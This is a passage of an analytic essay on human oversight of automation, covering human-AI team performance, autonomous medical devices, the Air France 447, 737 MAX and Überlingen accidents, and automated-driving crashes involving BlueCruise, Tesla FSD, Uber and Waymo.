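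The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

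In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results therefore apply to people in that role and are weak evidence about people who watch a system that acts by default. The comparison is also slightly biased against the human-AI combinations, because picking the better of two scores after the fact favours whichever was higher by chance.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern across 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

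Medical trials of language models have had similar results. Sánchez describes one by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 clinicians used a system that compared their diagnosis with its own and commented on the differences. They scored 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the combinations was not statistically significant. A better way of working together may therefore recover much of the benefit that Goh and colleagues' physicians missed.

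Neither trial justifies removing the doctor. Written cases supply the relevant facts, but in practice a doctor has to collect them by questioning and examining the patient. Average scores can also hide differences in harm. A doctor who worsens several of the AI's good answers but stops one fatal dose would lower the average score and still make patients safer.

### Systems that act without a clinician's approval

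Some medical devices already act without a clinician's approval, and they limit harm in different ways. In robotic eye surgery, human control may be too slow or imprecise to help. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter on medical devices, recommends continuous oversight and periodic reviews of results for such machines.

In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, Sánchez reports, an autonomous retinal screening system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If 100 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease, the system would find 87 of them, miss 13 and refer 84 healthy people to a specialist. For most of those 84, a false alarm means little more than an extra appointment, but the 13 with missed disease depend on their next screening to detect it. Diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly, so that screening may still be in time, but the system could make the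 same mistake on the same eye again.

In closed-loop insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts an insulin pump day and night without asking for approval. Users usually still have to enter their meals and can stop the pump, so they are on the loop while awake but often out of the loop while asleep. In a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2019, the share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% among closed-loop users and stayed at 59% in the comparison group.

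Too much insulin can make a person lose consciousness, so the pump's software limits doses, cuts delivery when it predicts low glucose, and sounds alarms. If it loses the sensor's signal, it typically returns to a preset rate. Frequent readings also let it correct small dosing errors before they build up, but not if the sensor is wrong. A sensor that reads too high makes the pump deliver too much insulin, and may then hide the resulting fall in glucose.

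In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews some prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. The system can renew about 190 common medicines, excluding controlled drugs, and cannot start a new treatment. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI handles that class alone.

That check would catch frequent errors but could easily miss rare ones. Even if doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. A system that made a dangerous mistake once in 200 renewals would have a 29% chance of making none in the 250 checked. Limiting the pilot to medicines that patients already take reduces the harm from each mistake, but a drug that was safe last year can become dangerous if, for example, the patient's kidneys have since failed.

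### Failures in service

Software can also fail in ways that a clinician who sees one alert at a time can't easily detect. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false, as Sánchez recounts.

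Other faults arise when hospitals connect the software to their own equipment. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a coding error at NHS Grampian in Scotland that kept the scans of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching the AI. Human readers still screened those women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the data Google's mammography software received in live use differed from its earlier test data, and that its threshold for flagging scans needed recalibration.

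Recalls give a rough idea of how common device faults are. A 2025 analysis in JAMA Health Forum counted 182 recalls among 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. The recalls involved 60 devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. These counts don't show how many patients were harmed, because a recall can follow a fault that hurt nobody, and the number of times clinicians used each device is usually unknown.

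Reports of injuries are incomplete too. The FDA requires manufacturers and hospitals to report certain serious events, but reporting is mostly voluntary for individual clinicians, who must first suspect the device. Someone with diabetes can detect a faulty glucose sensor with a finger-prick test. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave falsely low readings, and said it had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths that might be connected. A radiologist who misses a tumour after the AI flags nothing has no such test and may never learn of the mistake.

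Public lists of AI incidents do not fill this gap. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI-Induced Automation Bias Reduces Mammogram Diagnostic Accuracy* (2023) classifies Dratsch and colleagues' experiment as an incident that harmed people's health, but the experiment used mammograms from 2017 to 2019, and the readings did not affect anyone's care.

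## Accident investigations in aviation

An airliner crash usually leaves a much fuller record than a missed tumour. Flight recorders store hundreds of measurements and the sounds in the cockpit, so investigators can work out what the automation did, which warnings the crew received and how each pilot moved the controls. They can also simulate the aircraft with different inputs to see how it would have responded. They can't simulate the crew in the same way, so claims about what better-trained pilots would have done are less certain.

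Investigators also mostly study failures. When a crew corrects a fault and lands normally, the only trace may be a short entry in a maintenance log. Investigators can therefore explain why a particular recovery failed, but they can't tell from accident reports how often crews succeed.

### Air France 447: a sudden handover

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had just left for his rest break, and two copilots were flying. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected inconsistent speeds, and the autopilot disconnected.

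| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 seconds | The left airspeed display works again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins |
| About 1 minute | All three airspeed displays agree |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the ocean, killing everyone on board |

One copilot said almost at once that he had the controls. His takeover time was excellent by the standards of the simulator studies, but his inputs were wrong. He raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. It then stalled, meaning the angle at which the wings met the air (the angle of attack) was too steep for them to produce enough lift. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall, but the copilot mostly held it up or left the stick in neutral.

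The BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without his inputs. In the simulation, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The blocked probes alone would therefore not have caused the stall in that time, and the crew still had more than three minutes when the probes cleared.

The crew could see that the automation had disconnected, but not why. The flight-control computers had a monitor designed to detect blocked probes, but the crew saw only a fast-changing list of messages about the consequences. Both pilots noticed within about ten seconds that they had lost reliable speed readings, but neither connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which they had practised a few months earlier in a simulator session without all those messages.

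The pilots had also lost their usual protection against stalling. In normal operation, the A330's computers limit the angle of attack so that pilots can't stall the aircraft. Without reliable airspeed readings, the computers switched to a mode that lacks this limit. The other copilot read out the name of the new mode, but the BEA thought that the pilot flying might not have understood what it meant and might still have believed that a stall was impossible.

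The flight director and the stall warning may also have misled him. The flight director, a pair of bars that show pilots where to steer, disappeared and came back several times, and it was indicating a climb when the continuous stall warning began. Once the aircraft was deep in the stall, the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning stopped. When he lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose back up, which stopped the warning.

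The captain came back to a rapid descent, intermittent alarms and two colleagues who told him they had lost control. Like them, he never identified the stall. This is relevant to proposals for solo cruise because the resting pilot would return to the flight in much the same way.

The pilots had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, more than four times the ten seconds' notice that a level 3 car normally gives its driver. More time might have helped, but they did not correctly understand what was wrong. They had also practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew a stall was coming.

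### The 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. On both flights, false readings from a sensor activated software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

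Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to pitch the nose up at high angles of attack. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the system worked. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, when the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS moved the stabiliser again if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later.

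The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a sensor stuck at a high reading could trigger it repeatedly. During development, Boeing extended MCAS from high speeds to low speeds, where the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect. This raised the largest single movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

#### How the assumption lowered the rating

Boeing's pilots tested unintended MCAS activation in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor. A real sensor failure would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Later crews therefore had to deal with several problems at once, rather than the single obvious one the test pilots faced.

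Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and respond within a few seconds, so it rated the hazard "major". The low-speed simulator evaluation led to a lower rating, "minor", according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design in which one bad sensor could trigger the movement, because the rules allow no single failure to cause a catastrophe.

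The Boeing 737 MAX crews responded more slowly than Boeing had assumed. On both accident flights and on an earlier Lion Air flight with the same fault, the first activation of MCAS, an automatic trim system, ran for nine or ten seconds before the pilots reversed it with their trim switches. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain began trimming about three seconds after the automatic movement had ended. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses.

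#### Three crews with the same problem

The earlier Lion Air flight was in the same aircraft, the evening before the crash. Mechanics in Bali had just replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, but the new one read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground. The captain compared the instruments, worked out that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer, whose display was correct. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned them that the aircraft was diving.

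After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain used two switches to cut off electric power to the stabiliser. When he later restored the power, the problem returned, so he cut the power off again. The crew then flew to Jakarta, trimming by hand, with the stick shaker active for about 96 minutes. Even this successful crew responded more slowly than Boeing had assumed, cutting off the power more than two minutes after the captain had reported an instrument failure to air traffic control.

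The next morning's crew never cut off MCAS, which activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept reversing it for most of that time, then passed control to the first officer without explaining how much he had been trimming. The first officer made smaller corrections, and the force he needed on the column rose to 103 pounds (about 47 kg). US certification rules limit a brief two-handed pull to 75 pounds in the manoeuvres they cover.

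The KNKT found several differences between the crews. The first crew's captain had discussed the sensor with an engineer before take-off, while the second crew's cockpit recording contains no discussion of the earlier faults. The second crew's first officer took about four minutes to find the right checklist, and had struggled with similar tasks in training. Air traffic control gave the second crew eight heading changes, partly because they had not declared an emergency. Neither crew's manuals described MCAS, and a software error had disabled an alert that should have shown that the two sensors disagreed.

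The Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, which helped them identify the right switches and cut off the stabiliser's power. But they had not first trimmed the nose back to a normal position, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column, and the hand trim did not work for them. Flight recorder data suggest that they later restored the electric power. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft dived and crashed.

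Investigators still disagree about whether the crew could have saved the Ethiopian 737 MAX. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes formal comments in which the NTSB argued that correct use of existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". Ethiopia's investigators left those comments out of their final report, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself. The two sides also disagreed about the sensor, which the NTSB thought had most likely hit a bird. The argument about the crew is harder to settle because, even if a procedure works in principle, pilots may fail to carry it out while a stick shaker is rattling and the aircraft is diving.

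#### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. Boeing also restored the missing alert, and the FAA required simulator training.

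In the earlier formula, the redesign reduces λ, because one bad sensor no longer triggers MCAS, and U, because an unwanted activation has less effect. It relies much less on a high recovery probability. However, comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, and it would miss a fault that affected both in the same way.

### Überlingen: an instruction that caused the collision

On 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were on converging paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. The pilots are in the loop because they have to carry out the manoeuvre themselves.

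The controller on duty in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One Tupolev pilot said the TCAS instruction was to climb, but another replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the controller repeated his instruction. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended, and they collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions. All 71 people on board died, 69 of them on the Tupolev, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

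The collision happened about 1,100 feet below the altitude at which both aircraft had been cruising. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would probably have descended safely beneath it. In the formula, μK represents this harm, because the human instruction caused a working safeguard to contribute to the accident.

The Tupolev crew's choice was not obviously unreasonable at the time. The German accident bureau, BFU, gave its account of the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the bureau found international rules on responding to collision-avoidance systems ambiguous, so national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The bureau also criticised the training and safety management at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company. The controller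 was working alone and did not know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS. Under international rules, pilots must now follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it.

The Überlingen collision is good evidence that a late human intervention can be worse than none, but it doesn't show that controllers make flying more dangerous. TCAS is a last resort for the few conflicts that controllers fail to prevent, and the accident record doesn't include the many conflicts they resolve.

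### Authority, knowledge and time

| | Air France 447 | 737 MAX | Überlingen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held authority | The pilots, after the autopilot disconnected | MCAS by default, with pilots able to reverse it or cut its power | The Tupolev pilots, with conflicting instructions from TCAS and a controller |
| What the people knew | They had lost reliable speeds, but did not identify the stall | The Lion Air crews did not know MCAS existed; Boeing had told airlines about it before the Ethiopian flight | The pilots knew the instructions conflicted; the controller did not |
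| Time available | 46 seconds to the continuous stall warning | About eight minutes from the first activation on the Lion Air accident flight | 36 seconds from the first TCAS instructions |
| Whether the system announced the failure | The disconnection, but not its cause | Several side effects, but not the false activation | TCAS had not failed, and nothing revealed the controller's error to him |

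The time each crew had does not explain the outcomes well. The Lion Air accident crew had the longest and still did not identify the problem, while the crew that flew the plane the evening before succeeded partly because the captain quickly worked out which instruments to trust. In all three accidents, someone with authority lacked information that a machine or another person already had. The A330's computers had detected the false speeds, the MAX's second sensor gave a normal reading, and the Tupolev pilots knew about the TCAS instruction that the controller was contradicting.

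These systems all followed rules written by engineers. The BEA could recalculate how the A330's tail surfaces should have moved in response to the pilots' inputs, and the results matched the recorder data. Investigators could also replay a machine-learning system's inputs if the manufacturer had kept the exact version of the model, but the replay might not reveal a rule that explains the output. Such a system can also be wrong when every sensor works. Repairs would be harder to check too. Boeing could add a comparison between two sensors and reason about its effects, whereas retraining a model to correct one error can change its behaviour in other situations.

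The findings about people should carry over better, because a pilot who faces contradictory alarms has much the same problem whatever kind of software produced them. The same is true of a designer who assumes that pilots will respond immediately without testing this under realistic conditions.

### What crews handled safely

Lists of similar accidents can show whether a problem recurs. The BEA's list of earlier crashes involving false airspeeds or stalls includes five stall accidents between 1996 and 2009, and investigators recommended changes to training after each one. In another case from 1996, maintenance workers left tape over the pressure sensors of an Aeroperu Boeing 757. The crew received overspeed and stall warnings at the same time and asked a controller for their altitude. But the controller's figure came from the aircraft's own false data, and the crew flew into the sea. Twenty-two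 years later, the Lion Air first officer also asked a controller for the aircraft's altitude.

Such lists leave out the crews who coped with the same faults. The BEA partly made up for this by studying 13 other cases in which A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, continuous false readings lasted up to three minutes and 20 seconds, and nine crews received stall warnings. All 13 crews kept their aircraft within its safe limits.

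None of the 13 flights was lost, which is encouraging, but the loss rate could still be as high as about 21%. Adding Air France 447 gives one loss in 14, or 7%. That figure is probably too high, because the crash prompted the study, but leaving the crash out makes the rate look too low. The 13 cases also include only those that crews reported. The BEA excluded a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM because it had no crew report, although both pilots had pulled the nose up sharply after the autopilot disconnected. They pushed it down when the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

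The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 successful crews had used the unreliable-airspeed procedure, as regulators expected, and four had not correctly identified the problem. Most crews simply kept the aircraft steady or descended. Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew about the blocked probes and were working on better ones, but they considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no flight had strayed far from its path. The good outcomes hid the fact that crews were not using the procedure.

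Boeing had a similar record of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker activated. The KNKT reports that 21 crews returned to their departure airport, three diverted, five continued and one crew's choice is unknown. This suggests that pilots usually cope with a false stall warning, but the list can't give a recovery rate because it omits the Lion Air flight that crashed. The only MAX flight it includes is the Lion Air flight that landed safely before the crash the next morning. The other 29 aircraft also had no MCAS.

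Automation sometimes recovers the aircraft after a failure. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 in cruise pitched down without a command from its pilots, injuring passengers. The autopilot stayed engaged and limited the loss of altitude, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Airbus's analysis suggested that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer, and within a month of the incident regulators required airlines to correct thousands of aircraft with the same vulnerability.

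The captain who had recovered the Lion Air aircraft told the engineers in Jakarta about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but he did not mention the stick shaker or the switches he had used to stop the stabiliser. The engineers cleaned the lines to the pressure sensors and released the aircraft. Overnight, the captain also filed a safety report that described automatic trim moving in the wrong direction. The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 a.m., two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

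## Crash investigations on the road

Cars record much less than airliners. In one of the crashes below, the car saved only five seconds of data on where its driver was looking, and the module meant to store its sensor detections recorded nothing. Investigators have to fill such gaps with tyre marks, phone records and interviews, but a driver may refuse to talk, as one did here through his lawyer.

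The person responsible for catching the automation's mistakes also varies more on the road than in a cockpit, and may be an ordinary driver, a paid test operator or someone watching a screen in another state.

### Two BlueCruise drivers who were not watching

BlueCruise, Ford's level 2 system, steers and controls speed on certain mapped highways. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night in separate crashes, killing three people in total. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both investigations.

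| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Braking or evasive steering, by driver or car | None | None |
| Longest time the stopped vehicle could have been in view | About 12 s | About 5 s |
| Last distraction alert | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Monitoring system's rating of the driver in the last 5 s | Attentive | Attentive |
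| Ford driver's alcohol level | No signs of intoxication | About 0.14–0.19 g/dL (legal standard 0.08) |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked back and forth between the navigation screen and the road, looking at the road for at most about one second in total. His final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. He had a clear view of the stationary Honda for almost 400 metres, and his car could have stopped in about 80 metres at a deceleration of 7 m/s², so he had more than nine seconds in which to start braking. A driver ahead of him had seen the Honda and changed lanes in time.

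BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to check where the driver is looking. It alerts a driver who looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance back resets the timer. A driver could therefore avoid every alert while watching the road only about 4% of the time. At the San Antonio driver's speed, the car travels 167 metres in five seconds.

A glance that short is rarely enough to spot a stopped car. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. Only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. This is the same low-prevalence effect found in the laboratory studies, but here people had even less time to look.

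In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact, but a picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. The monitoring system could not distinguish watching the road from looking at an object held in front of it.

#### What the extra speed did

The Philadelphia driver was going 72.4 mph, about 27 mph over the 45 mph limit. At that speed a car covers about 32 metres a second and has roughly 2.6 times the kinetic energy it would have at the limit.

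Speed also shortened the time she had to respond. Given the curve and crest of the road, she could have seen the stopped cars from about 160 metres away. At 72.4 mph, the Ford needed 75 metres to brake to a stop, which left her 2.6 seconds to start braking. At 45 mph she would have had 6.5 seconds. The average takeover in the simulator studies took 2.72 seconds, so even a typical sober driver travelling at 72.4 mph might have hit the car, although braking would have made the impact much slower. She may also have had less than the full 160 metres, because a car ahead of her had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. Its driver missed them but lost control and hit the barriers.

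Ford's software did little to prevent the speeding. An optional feature adjusts the cruising speed to the speed limit, but drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph more. The car's map showed the usual 55 mph limit, not the lower work-zone limit, so the feature could have permitted 75 mph if the forward camera had missed the signs. The car does not record whether the feature is on. The NTSB listed Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as a contributing factor.

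#### Why the cars did not brake

The NTSB criticised BlueCruise for letting drivers use it with automatic emergency braking switched off. Both drivers had left the braking on, but it never activated.

Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told investigators that it wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs, overpasses and bridge supports. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but it doesn't mention this cut-off.

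Emergency braking has no such cut-off, but it requires a confidence rating of 5, on a scale from 0 to 5, from the combined camera and radar data. In Philadelphia, the sensors first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0. The software requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, so for the driver this was effectively a silent failure.

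Ford replied that it would not expect current braking systems of this kind to respond to a stationary car in such conditions, and that it balanced missed hazards against false alarms in line with the rest of the industry. This is a reasonable account of the engineering problem, because the threshold has to be higher when the hazard is rarer, as with the gauge in the laboratory calculation. Drivers on an almost empty highway at night don't expect a stationary car either, so the human and the machine tend to miss the same hazards.

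#### Alcohol and overreliance

The monitoring camera was not designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. A separate Ford feature detects drowsiness from uneven steering, but it works only when the driver, rather than the car, is steering. Alcohol may have contributed to the San Antonio crash too. The driver of the stationary Honda, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, although investigators could not determine why he had stopped in the middle lane.

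The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. The evidence is stronger in San Antonio, where the driver was sober, knew the system well and had received two distraction alerts within half a minute. In Philadelphia, alcohol, a phone and speeding could have caused the crash without any automation. About three in ten US traffic deaths involve a drunk driver. Two crashes also cannot show whether BlueCruise makes distraction more common, since drivers of ordinary cars look at navigation screens too. But a driver steering by hand has to look up often enough to stay in the lane, and BlueCruise removes that need.

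The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring system add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, and recognise when a driver is looking at a phone held up in line with the road. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running. The NTSB (2026) called for federal performance standards, and its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, warned against a "hands off" approach to hands-free driving.

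Better driver monitoring would probably have produced more alerts in both cars. It would do less for drivers like those in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, who looked straight at an obstacle and still hit it. Better emergency braking would help both groups of drivers, and a recent US safety standard includes tests for scenarios like these two crashes.

Nobody knows how many similar crashes have happened. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called. US rules require manufacturers to report serious crashes involving level 2 systems, but only once they learn of them. Ford had reported 35 by the end of 2025.

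### Tesla drivers with little or no warning

The BlueCruise drivers could have seen the danger if they had looked, but the drivers in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating may not have known that their cameras' view had become impaired.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is also a level 2 system. In 2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. It added software to detect when poor visibility had degraded the cameras and to warn the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, including one that killed someone and one that injured someone.

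According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software in these crashes failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. In further crashes found in Tesla's records, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The timing of the alert matters because drivers cannot judge the cameras' view from their own. A driver with sunglasses and a lowered visor may see the road well while glare obscures the camera's view. In thick fog, the driver may see no better than the camera, so an alert would help only if it came early enough for the driver to slow down.

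Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said that a new way of processing camera data, which it calls "direct photon-counting", eliminates the glare problem. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

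On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, with six more incidents to examine. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last investigative step, after which the agency can close the case or seek a recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, raises the possibility that the drivers did not know that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

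In August 2026, NHTSA granted Tesla's request for more time and moved the deadline for eight of its answers to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). These include the answers on the radar document and the detailed data on each crash, so the most useful evidence had not yet been provided.

Nine crashes among millions of cars are weak evidence of how often the warnings fail, because nobody has published how often FSD encounters glare or fog, or how often drivers take over safely. The true number of crashes may also be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently.

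Sometimes a driver causes the crash by intervening. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver in Texas overrode Tesla's Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, then hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. In the earlier formula, this belongs under μK, the harm people do by intervening wrongly. A driver-monitoring camera that only checks where the driver is looking would not have helped.

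### A safety driver in Tempe

Companies that test automated cars often pay someone to sit behind the wheel and take over when necessary. These operators are trained, and watching the road is their job, so one might expect them to do better than ordinary drivers.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash gave this sequence:

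| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 seconds | The classification changes several times, between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 seconds | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | The software calculates that steering will not be enough, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car starts to slow down |
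| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but the software did not correctly predict her path because it discarded her previous movements each time it changed her classification. It also could not classify someone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk, and Herzberg was not near one.

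Uber's engineers deliberately suppressed emergency braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the software often detected hazards that weren't there and braking hard for each of them would have been dangerous. If a collision was unavoidable after that second, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other.

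The car was travelling at about 43 mph when the delay began. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², I roughly estimate that it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph instead of 39, with less than a fifth of the energy. This ignores the fraction of a second that brakes need to reach full force, but also the extra time Herzberg would have had to get out of the way. Volvo ran 20 simulations with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

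Uber was relying on the operator to brake when the car did not, but she had spent about a third of the trip looking down, towards a phone streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and failing to supervise its operators. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which removed the colleague most likely to notice that an operator was not watching.

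The Tempe operator made the same mistake as the San Antonio driver, even though she was paid to watch. Her role may have made boredom worse, since she drove the same test route repeatedly with little to do. Uber suspended testing after the crash. It later removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on during tests and went back to two people per car. These changes make it less likely that one inattentive person is the only safeguard.

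### Remote staff who answer or steer

People can influence driverless taxis from a distance. Waymo's level 4 cars can send questions to remote-assistance staff, who answer them but do not steer the cars.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, but nobody was hurt.

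The software correctly stopped the car, but the agent's wrong answer led it to move again. The car had waited for that answer, whereas BlueCruise drives without waiting for approval and the driver can override it. If nobody had replied, the car would presumably have stayed where it was, probably doing no worse than delaying the traffic behind it.

The agent was evidently paying enough attention to answer. But someone in Michigan sees only what the car's cameras send, joins after the situation has started, and has to answer a narrow question quickly. Investigators have not yet explained what the agent could see or why the answer was wrong. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied, so being at the scene did not guarantee the right decision either.

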